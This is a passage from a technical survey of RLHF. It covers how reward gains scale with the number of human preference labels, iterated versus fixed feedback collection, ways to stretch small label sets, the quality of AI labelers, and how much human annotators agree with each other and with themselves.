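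$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The limit from the labels is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The labels give the policy no information about other responses, so on average those are worth no more than the starting policy's answers. The policy can therefore do no better than the best of the $2pM$ relevant responses. The calculation is the same as before, with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The 1 accounts for the option of giving a response that nobody has judged.

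The limit would be the same even if the annotators had recorded each response's exact true reward, because the argument doesn't depend on what they said about the responses. More informative questions can therefore bring a developer closer to the limit, but in this model only judging more responses, or having each judgement apply to more prompts, can raise it.

Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt, so $p = 0.01$. The formula gives these ceilings:

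| Comparisons ($M$) | Judged responses relevant to a prompt ($2pM$) | Ceiling on the gain | Budget $K$ with the same ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.47σ | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 3.26σ | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 3.90σ | 7.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 4.45σ | 9.9 |

Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling by a fifth. Going from 100,000 to a million raises it by another 14% but costs ten times as much. Since $p$ and $M$ appear only as a product, making each judgement relevant to ten times as many prompts would raise the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many judgements.

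The last column implies that the budget $K$ should grow in step with $\log(pM)$, because the two limits meet when $K = \log(1+2pM)$. Ten times as many labels justify adding about 2.3 to $K$. A developer who has 100,000 comparisons but keeps $K$ at 5.3 has a ceiling of 3.26σ, the same as with 10,000. Raising $K$ to 7.6 with only 10,000 comparisons doesn't raise the ceiling either, and the extra divergence takes the policy beyond what the labels cover.

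The rule is better for adjusting a budget than for setting one, because nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset. The right number of judgements also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning diverges far more from the initial model than best-of-n sampling does for a similar improvement.

A ceiling can be much higher than anything a developer will reach, so Aouad and colleagues also prove a guarantee. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair among them, and choose highly ranked responses within the budget. For large $M$ and $K$, the gain is at least about

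$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$$

The logarithm of $\sqrt{M}$ is half the logarithm of $M$, so the guarantee and the ceiling eventually differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. The theorem requires $p\sqrt{2M}$ to be at least 4, which for $p = 0.01$ means at least 80,000 comparisons. With only 10,000 comparisons the guarantee does not apply, so 3.26σ is only an upper limit.

In the theory, gains level off rather than decline after a peak, because the proofs assume a reward model that makes ideal use of the labels. Real reward models extrapolate badly, which is another reason not to exceed the budget that the labels support.

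### Testing the law with a simulated judge

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They took 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, generated 600 responses to each and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, each reward model chose among up to 8,192 responses, and the researchers recorded the highest true reward its choices reached at any number of candidates.

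For the smallest reward model, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. Across all three sizes, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 97.0–99.2% when the judge always chose the response it scored higher. Reweighting the responses by their scores, an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gave nearly the same results as best-of-n sampling.

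The researchers repeated the runs with noisy labels, drawing each choice at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. This changed 33.6% of the labels. The fit fell to 94.7–96.3%, and the peak reward still grew in the same slow way.

These results are strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with the number of labels, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest model and fit slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ on its noisy labels. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range, though statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger models with noiseless labels.

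The experiments also fall short of what a developer would need. The researchers found each peak by consulting the true reward, which a developer can only estimate by paying for more human judgements. They measured the height of the peak, which doesn't directly test the rule for choosing $K$. They selected from responses that a fixed model had already written and left training a policy to future work.

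The numbers are particularly hard to apply to human data because the same judge provided the labels and scored the results, so any bias it had was treated as correct. If annotators reliably prefer answers that flatter them, the formula will describe improvement at the wrong task. Gao and colleagues note a similar limitation in their own simulation, which leaves out any mismatch between what people choose and what they want.

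Real datasets also rarely have 300 pairs per prompt; InstructGPT's had at most 36. In the experiment, 600 comparisons covered two prompts and 9,000 covered 30, whereas a real dataset of 9,000 would probably cover thousands. That wider coverage might make each label more or less useful, and we can't tell which from these experiments. A developer can measure how quickly returns diminish on their own data by training reward models on a tenth, a third and all of it, then checking the answers each model selects against new human judgements.

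### Why labels go out of date

The scaling law assumes that the developer chooses all the pairs in advance, without knowing anything about their rewards. A developer who collects labels in batches can instead train on the first batch, then ask annotators to judge the better responses that the improved policy produces.

The first annotators, for example, chose between a brisk reply to the presenter and a warm one. After some training, both replies are warm, and they differ in whether the advice suits someone with one evening left. The old labels contain little information about that difference. A common remedy, according to *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), is to keep updating the reward model. The paper proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's internal activations, so that it can track changes in the policy without full retraining.

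*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project that repeatedly improved chatbots already in public use, reports tests of reward models on batches of preferences collected after their training data. The models identified the preferred response only 55–60% of the time in static chats and 50–55% in interactive ones, compared with 50% for guessing. As later batches were added to the training data, accuracy on the whole collection rose from 65.2% to 74.6% for static chats and from 57.3% to 65.0% for interactive ones. A changing policy may not fully explain the low accuracy on later batches, because the prompts and annotators may have changed too, and two responses from a better model can be harder to tell apart.

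### Anthropic's weekly updates

The best-known early attempt to keep labels current is Anthropic's 2022 work. Bai and colleagues had noticed that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and suspected that the training data had too few examples of very good responses. They therefore had annotators talk to their best trained policy, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy. They did this about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons.

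Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses more alike, which would leave annotators with few differences to judge. The researchers partly avoided this by showing annotators responses from several versions of the policy at once. The comparisons still became harder, and the final reward model matched annotators' choices on 74% of pairs from the original model but 67% of pairs from the weekly updates.

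The updated policies did better, but they had also learned from more data and with better training settings. To separate these effects, Bai and colleagues trained two policies of 52 billion parameters with identical settings and equal amounts of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other learned from about 15,000 comparisons each from the original model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly updates. Annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

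With datasets of equal size, labels on better responses were more useful. The experiment doesn't show that the labels had to be collected weekly, since only a third of the mixture came from the updates and another third from a single improvement to the original model. The researchers also note that their pool of annotators changed and probably improved during the project, which would favour the later data.

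### Fixed and renewed feedback compared

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) says that most implementations of RLHF still collect preference data once, from fixed policies. Collecting it repeatedly requires new responses, annotation and training every round, so whether this is worthwhile depends on how much each round adds.

Gao and colleagues made a prediction from their formula. Suppose a policy travels a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward increases by

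$$\beta d \log k$$

Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, while going from three to four adds only $0.29\,\beta d$, so the early rounds should matter most.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found roughly this pattern over four rounds. They used small models and a simulated judge, with labels for 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at the same distance, although some over-optimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

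A reward model trained only on the newest labels clearly beat the first-round model trained on the same number of labels, so having current labels helped by itself. Keeping the labels from all four rounds worked best, so old comparisons evidently remain somewhat useful, at least when there are only a few thousand in total. Restarting the policy from its original state in every round was also safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

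It is harder to say how often to renew the judgements. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared three schedules using a 9-billion-parameter policy and a simulated judge trained on real human feedback. The fixed schedule collected every choice on the original policy's responses. The periodic schedule retrained the reward model and policy after every 25,600 choices, and the continuous one updated both after every 64. With the same number of choices, the periodic and continuous schedules both did much better than the fixed one.

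One version of continuous training matched the fixed schedule's results with fewer than 20,000 choices instead of 200,000. That version also picked the most informative pairs to ask about, so timing alone doesn't account for the difference. The schedules also differed in how they updated the policy, and the researchers tuned each one by trial and error. They project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, which extrapolates well beyond their data.

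Earlier versions of continuous updating improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. The signal is normally the reward model's estimated probability that a response would win, minus one half. A team using human annotators would also need them available throughout training, and the experiment doesn't measure what that would cost.

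The newest controlled comparison, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026), tests whether renewal needs new labels. It gave fixed and repeated DPO the same initial labels, again from a simulated judge. The repeated version trained a reward model on those labels, generated new responses with the current policy, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. It did this three times without any further labels from the judge.

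The repeated version won, which is surprising at first, since reprocessing the same labels can't add information about what people want. Zhang and colleagues argue that part of the advantage comes from having a separate reward model, which recovered the judge's preferences more accurately than DPO did. To test this, they ran DPO on the original pairs but partly replaced each yes-or-no label with the reward model's estimated probability. They also tried all three methods with labels flipped at random. The table gives the average percentage of wins against two sets of reference responses, for a policy of 2.8 billion parameters:

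| Training | No added flips | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the original pairs | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| The same pairs, with the reward model's probabilities | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| Three rounds of new responses, labelled by the reward model | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 |

When no flips were added, using the probabilities closed about half of the win-rate gap without any new responses. Much of the rest of the gap probably came from training on the policy's own current responses, which earlier researchers had thought was the main benefit of renewal.

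With 45% of labels flipped, the win rate was 19% after the first round and repetition lowered it in each of the next two, because the policy was learning from the reward model's mistakes. Labels that bad are little better than random, and human data is usually nearer the 30% column, where repetition still beat ordinary DPO. Even so, a developer who lets a reward model label new responses should first have people judge a small sample of them, and pay for a new batch of human labels if people often disagree with the reward model.

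## Making a small set of human labels go further

A developer who can afford only a few thousand human judgements can try to make each one more widely useful. According to the scaling law described above, this can help as much as collecting more judgements. One way is to have people label some pairs carefully and language models label similar ones. The developer can also be more selective about which pairs to label, create artificial variants of labelled pairs, or train a much smaller reward model.

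### Spreading checked labels over millions of pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public datasets. Language models had written nearly all the text and supplied many of the labels. The researchers aimed to identify which labels to trust, using fewer than 20 human annotators.

The first stage covered under a million pairs. Language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, whether it had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what the user probably wanted and how to judge the responses. For a small set of pairs, annotators corrected these notes and chose the better response. The researchers then went through these steps eight times:

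1. Train a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and test it on the human-labelled ones. For each human-labelled pair, record $p$, the probability that the reward model gives to the person's choice.
2. For each of those pairs, fetch $k$ unchecked pairs with similar prompts and notes, where

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

3. Have several language models vote on the fetched pairs, after showing them up to eight similar pairs that people have labelled. Annotators also label more pairs by hand.

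Suppose annotators preferred practical advice over four paragraphs of sympathy for the panicking presenter, but the reward model gives their choice a probability of only 0.3. Step 2 then fetches eight pairs in which people ask for similar help. It would fetch four if the probability were 0.6, and only one if it were 0.9. Each mistake therefore adds at least twice as many new pairs as a correct answer.

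The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human work. The researchers trained another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone. They kept a pair if its existing label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the AI judges. They ran the AI judges only on pairs where the first reward model disagreed with the label, which saved a lot of computation.

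About 26 million pairs passed the filter. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and with 92% of its reversals. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the pairs that passed averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding rejected pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

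Liu, Zeng and colleagues used an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, to test how much the human labels had contributed. The table gives average benchmark scores during the first stage:

| Training data | Start | After 1 round | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, unfiltered | 70.0 | 70.5 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 71.5 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 74.0 | 79.0 |
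| The same, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 77.0 | 83.0 |

Another 12 million unfiltered pairs in the second stage added almost nothing. The likely reason is systematic bias in their labels.

The human labels improved the reward model more when annotators had more information and better tools. In a first-round test, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the model by 0.4 points, which is within the variation between the batches they labelled. Adding the AI-written notes raised the improvement to 1.1 points. When annotators could also use search engines and AI assistants to check facts and run code, it reached 3.2 points. A developer with a small budget may therefore do better to collect fewer labels and spend more on checking the responses behind each one.

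Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated \$0.10 to \$0.70. The team produced 2,000–3,000 a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000–120,000 in total. These labels made up less than half a percent of the final dataset and cost about \$8,000 to \$84,000. The true cost was higher, since some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay and the AI judges needed computing time.

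Liu, Zeng and colleagues also made the task easier by prioritizing objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those that annotators couldn't decide. About three-quarters of the pairs had an objective answer. The choice between a warm and a brisk reply to the presenter would have been a low priority. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

### Choosing which pairs to label

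The Skywork team looked for existing pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes. A developer generating new responses can also choose which two to show the annotator. This is a form of *active learning*, in which the current model's predictions determine what to label next.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt and a set of small reward models score every response. The average of a response's scores is its estimated reward $\hat r$, and their spread $s$ measures uncertainty. This gives each response an upper bound $\hat r + cs$ and a lower bound $\hat r - cs$, where $c$ sets the width of the range. The researchers selected one pair of responses per prompt, obtained a label, and updated the reward models after every 64 prompts.

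They proposed two ways to select the pair. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, which is the upper bound of one response's score minus the lower bound of the other's. Suppose the estimates for three replies to the presenter are 3 ± 0.5, 0 ± 0.5 and 0.5 ± 2. DeltaUCB pairs the first with the third, because their gap could be as large as 5, compared with 4 for the first and second. The other method, DRTS, draws a random score for each response within its range and picks the response with the highest score. It then draws new scores and picks the response with the lowest.

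The table compares these with other methods on about 60,000 prompts. The first result is the average gain on four benchmarks after DPO. The second is the gain on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, for a reward model trained on the same pairs. Both are in percentage points.

| Pair selected | Responses judged per prompt | Gain after DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
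| The most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two that are probably among the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable best and probable worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest possible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Best and worst after judging all | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large model's response over a small model's | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With DPO, 5,000–10,000 pairs chosen by the new methods, DRTS and DeltaUCB, gave better results than 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 chosen pairs to match the full dataset without active selection. Even that advantage is uncertain, because when Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection five times, the average gains for reward models were 27.7 points with DRTS and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as for random pairs. The gains after DPO held up much better, at 11.4 and 10.1 points.

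The result in the last row of the table is surprising because the method used no labels. It treated a 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than a 0.6-billion-parameter model's. DPO seems to benefit from a strong contrast between the two answers, whether or not anyone has checked which is better. The labels were more useful for training reward models, and the unlabelled pairs did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

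Labels for pairs with a large predicted gap are less informative because they are easy to predict. A label that the developer could have guessed with 95% confidence carries only about 0.29 bits of information, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. Such pairs would teach a model to prefer good advice for the presenter to nonsense, but they probably wouldn't help it choose between two good replies.

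These savings also have not been shown with human annotators. The labels came from a language model with 235 billion parameters, which scored each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The small reward models were built on top of one from the Skywork project that had already been trained on millions of pairs. A developer starting with a few hundred labels would have much poorer estimates of both reward and uncertainty. Generating 30 responses per prompt also takes a lot of compute, although using only the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well.

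### Learning from a thousand pairs

Some developers can't collect many more labels, however well they choose them. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, started with 1,000 pairs and made artificial ones without writing new text. They relied on *embeddings*. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a prompt and response, and it represents much of their meaning. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings.

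The researchers trained a small network to compress each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstruct it. The training also pushed preferred and rejected responses apart. They then added a little random noise to the 16 numbers before reconstructing, which produced an artificial embedding, similar to the original, for a response nobody had written. They paired the original and artificial embeddings of preferred responses with those of rejected ones, and trained a small reward model on the pairs.

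This only works if the artificial pairs keep the right order. Tao and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that with high probability

$$\text{artificial reward gap} \;\ge\; \text{original reward gap} - O(\sigma\sqrt{d}) - O(\varepsilon)$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, $d$ is the number of compressed dimensions (16 here) and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. A pair with a large gap can tolerate some noise, but a close pair may end up reversed. If the original label was wrong, the method produces more copies of the mistake.

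The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of 16 responses, then scoring its pick with a separate reward model. On Anthropic's dialogue data, expanding the 1,000 pairs eightfold with artificial pairs raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20. Writing new responses and labelling them with an existing reward model raised it only to 1.73 for the same kind of small reward model, and to 1.93 for a fully trained one. Generating the artificial pairs took 0.2 hours, compared with 3.6 hours for the text responses.

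The method adds no new information about what people want. It probably helps by discouraging the reward model from treating nearly identical responses very differently, which is a common problem with so few examples. The amount of noise therefore matters. With four times the original data, the score was 1.96 at a noise variance of 0.01 but 1.51 at 1. GPT-4 preferred a model fine-tuned on this reward model's choices 61% of the time, but no people judged the results.

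A developer can also reduce how much the reward model has to learn. For *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a language model's internal state into a few active features out of many thousands. People can often recognise what a feature represents. The researchers counted how often each feature was active in preferred and rejected responses, then selected the 128 most strongly associated with each group. Finally, they trained a small network to score a response from how strongly the model's internal state pointed in the direction of each of these 256 features.

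With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, this reward model ordered 94.4% of pairs correctly on a safety dataset, 90.2% on attempts to provoke harmful answers and 93.6% on truthfulness. It had less than 1% as many trainable parameters as ordinary reward models.

The selected features explain only a small part of this success. Random directions did almost as well, at 93.0%, 88.0% and 90.7%, and using the entire internal state did slightly better on the first two tasks. The language model evidently already represented the difference between good and bad answers, and a thousand labels were enough to find it. The sparse version was slightly better for filtering new training pairs from a 9-billion-parameter policy. The policy's safety score rose to 79.9%, compared with 78.7% with the entire internal state and 78.1% with no filter. On attempts to provoke harmful answers, two other reward models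 gave better results.

These are fairly clear distinctions, such as safe versus unsafe. A thousand labels might be less useful when the language model has no existing feature for the quality people care about.

### What AI labels add

The Skywork results show how much AI labels depend on human guidance. Liu, Zeng and colleagues had several kinds of annotator relabel the human-checked pairs, then measured agreement with the original labels:

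| Annotator | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

In the last row, the AI judges were partly learning one team's habits, because the original labels came from people who used AI tools and the examples came from the same set of labels. The result therefore doesn't mean that AI judges are better than people. The first two rows are more informative. They show that, without help, language models trailed people by 6 points on objective pairs and 13 on subjective ones.

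AI labels therefore extend human judgement to more cases, but they add the judge's own errors. The judge that Melikidze and colleagues used matched people's choices on 62.7% of comparisons in one benchmark. Some of the disagreement must reflect differences among people, but the judge may also have systematic biases, such as favouring confident answers. Benchmark scores don't reliably reveal such problems. In the same researchers' early experiments, using a Skywork reward model as the judge produced significantly worse policies, even though that model scored higher on RewardBench 2.

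Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, prove a related result about statistical estimates. In their setting, two AI models guess an answer, and a person can either say which guess is closer or supply the correct answer at a higher price. Unless people supply the correct answer for a meaningful share of the data, the estimate may not approach the truth, however many comparisons the developer buys. For example, if both models overrate the politeness of every message, choosing the closer rating won't remove the error. The same problem arises whenever people only choose between outputs with a shared fault, although the theorem itself isn't about reward models.

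For some judgements, AI labels may be little better than guesses. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether language models could tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic, where two of them work, explains that human judgement has to serve as the correct answer for tasks this hard to verify. The team therefore looked for cases where people agreed, having experts discuss their disagreements before revising their scores and keeping only labels in which the experts had strong confidence.

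That left 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing. One reader of the online post about the benchmark objected that neither the people nor the model had much chance to think. By the reader's estimate, people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used very little text to reason and couldn't search the web, so more effort might raise both scores.

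Assume, generously, that the model's real accuracy is 60% and its errors are random. The number of labels needed to average out random errors falls with the square of the labeler's lead over guessing. That lead is 27 points for people and 10 for the model, so about seven AI labels would be worth one human label. Seven AI labels could still cost less than one human label. But asking the same model seven times mostly repeats the same mistakes, and more labels won't help at all if its real accuracy is 50%.

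## Measuring and improving annotators' reliability

The comparisons between AI judges and people treated human labels as the right answers. But two people often choose different responses, and one person may choose differently on another day. What a developer should do depends on how often this happens and why.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators give the same label. The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors in 2022 is less impressive than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

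$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the contractors picked each side about equally often, 73% agreement gives a kappa of 0.46.

Kappa can also be low when annotators almost always agree, simply because the items hardly vary. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators agreed on 99.5% of 200 checks of test materials, yet kappa was 0. This happens when one annotator gives all 200 items the same label and the other gives it to 199. Random labelling in those proportions would produce the same agreement on average, so kappa is 0.

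For ordered scales, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, calculated it for two datasets of mostly real user requests. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call one response slightly or significantly better, or declare a tie. The weighted kappa was 0.268. For HelpSteer2, the NVIDIA dataset described earlier, the researchers used the difference between an annotator's two helpfulness ratings as the preference. The weighted kappa was 0.389 on about 12,000 pairs, including pairs left out of the public version because of high disagreement.

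These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.46, partly because both datasets allowed ties. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) shows how much ties can matter. Five people judged 120 pairs, and their agreement was 0.47 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that handles several annotators. In 63% of the disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, kappa averaged 0.68. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the others, which would tend to raise both agreement scores.

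Researchers measure whether people agree with themselves, or their *test–retest consistency*, by asking them the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one response in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response on 51 of 75 pairs (68.0%). They repeated their choice on 73.9% of pairs (34 of 46) when they had first called a response "much better", compared with 58.6% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

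The Bradley–Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but with so few judgements the 15-point gap could easily be chance. The overall figure is more striking, because these people changed their minds on about a third of the pairs even though they were judging answers to their own questions and didn't have to guess what another user wanted. The researchers kept only the 291 "much better" pairs for training and testing their reward model.

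### What 73% agreement implies

Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when they are both right or both wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73$$

which gives an error rate of about 16%. A perfect reward model would then match only 84% of individual labels, because the rest are wrong. A majority vote of three annotators would be right $0.84^3 + 3 \times 0.16 \times 0.84^2$, or about 93%, of the time.

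This calculation is useful as a warning against expecting a reward model to match every label. However, very different situations can also produce 73% agreement:

| What produces the agreement | One label is right | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, equally likely on every pair | 84% | 93% |
| Everyone picks the worse response on 20% of pairs and errs independently on the rest | 63% | 70% |
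| Everyone is right on 46% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% |

In the second row, errors aren't independent. Everyone prefers a longer but worse response on a fifth of the pairs, which raises the agreement rate. For overall agreement to still be 73%, the annotators must err more often on the remaining pairs, about 21% of the time. High agreement is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when the judges are likely to share mistakes. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed with one another on over 90% of 300 pairs, well above the agreement among people, but models with similar training may make similar errors.

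In the third row, all the errors are on pairs whose difference is too small for anyone to see. Extra votes don't help, because the majority of three guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

Annotators may also differ in skill. Someone who errs 5% of the time and someone who errs 24% of the time will agree on 73% of pairs, just like two people who each err 16% of the time. A third annotator can help to separate these cases. If $a_{ij}$ is the agreement between annotators $i$ and $j$, independent errors imply

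$$2a_{ij} - 1 = (1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$$

Three annotators provide three such equations, which are enough to find all three error rates.

Finally, annotators may disagree without anyone making an error. If 84% of people always prefer a warm reply to the panicking presenter and 16% always prefer a brisk one, two randomly chosen people will agree 73% of the time. A majority vote of three people would favor the warm reply 93% of the time, but it would only measure the majority's taste more reliably.

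### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues investigated why annotators strongly disagree. They selected pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, excluding those where every annotator had at most a slight preference. The selected pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 examples in each dataset, then applied it to 50 new examples from each. A pair could have several causes.

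| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other displays a prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in a response | A wrong method for a problem in number theory | 14% | 24% |
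| Taste in writing | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Challenging a loaded question gently or apologising and correcting it | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to suggest ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Technical level | A simpler or more technical account of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusing or helping | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
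| Limits of ability | Declining to solve a garbled sum or guessing what it means | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people want and few from mistakes. This is plausible for the pairs they studied, but they left out pairs with only slight preferences, where guessing is probably most common. They also assigned the causes themselves, with only moderate agreement (kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the full set of causes had to match). And a difference in length between two answers doesn't prove that annotators have firm preferences about length, since one who doesn't care might choose the short answer one day and the long one the next.

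Some of these people may have been happy with both responses. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants mark each of three responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. The researchers suggest that these responses reflect different cultural or practical points of view, and some of their examples support this, such as whether Malaysia became independent in 1957, with the Federation of Malaya, or in 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

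The 79% figure doesn't show this by itself. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable. When an annotation form forces them to pick one, two people who like the same answers may appear to disagree.

### Choices without a settled preference

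Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the more fundamental objection that some labels may not record a preference at all. They point to decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their own earlier answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer because someone had asked.

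Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from three other sources of an answer. An annotator may have no preference but answer because the form requires it, make up their mind on the spot based on whatever they happen to notice, or misread the response or misunderstand the task. The researchers expect these problems to be worst for unfamiliar questions about values, but accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

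Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, one person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone's rating of an identical exchange changed by at least 15 points, and judged that 25 reflected no preference and 14 a preference formed on the spot. They picked these cases because the ratings changed, so the proportions don't measure how common the problem is. In a wider set of 683 cases where someone rated two near-identical items, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points 20% of the time.

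The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When the same person rated two differently worded requests with equivalent meanings, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

All of this concerns ratings. An annotator whose score for the same greeting varies between 10 and 100 might still reliably prefer it to an insult. The repeated choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* are more relevant to preference pairs, but there were only 75.

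In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people chose between two responses and then explained some of their choices on a new page. In 200 trials, the page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they failed to report the swap 91% of the time. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but after the swap praised the accuracy of the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

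The experiment shows that people don't always remember which response they chose, and that their written reasons may be invented afterwards. This is a problem for developers who collect critiques on a separate page. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because the swap happened after people had made them. Someone can sensibly choose the better of two unfamiliar texts and forget a minute later which one they chose.

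There is also a good theoretical reply to the worry about unstable choices. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the random utility model, in which a person perceives the reward of a response plus some random amount:

$$\text{perceived reward} = r(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

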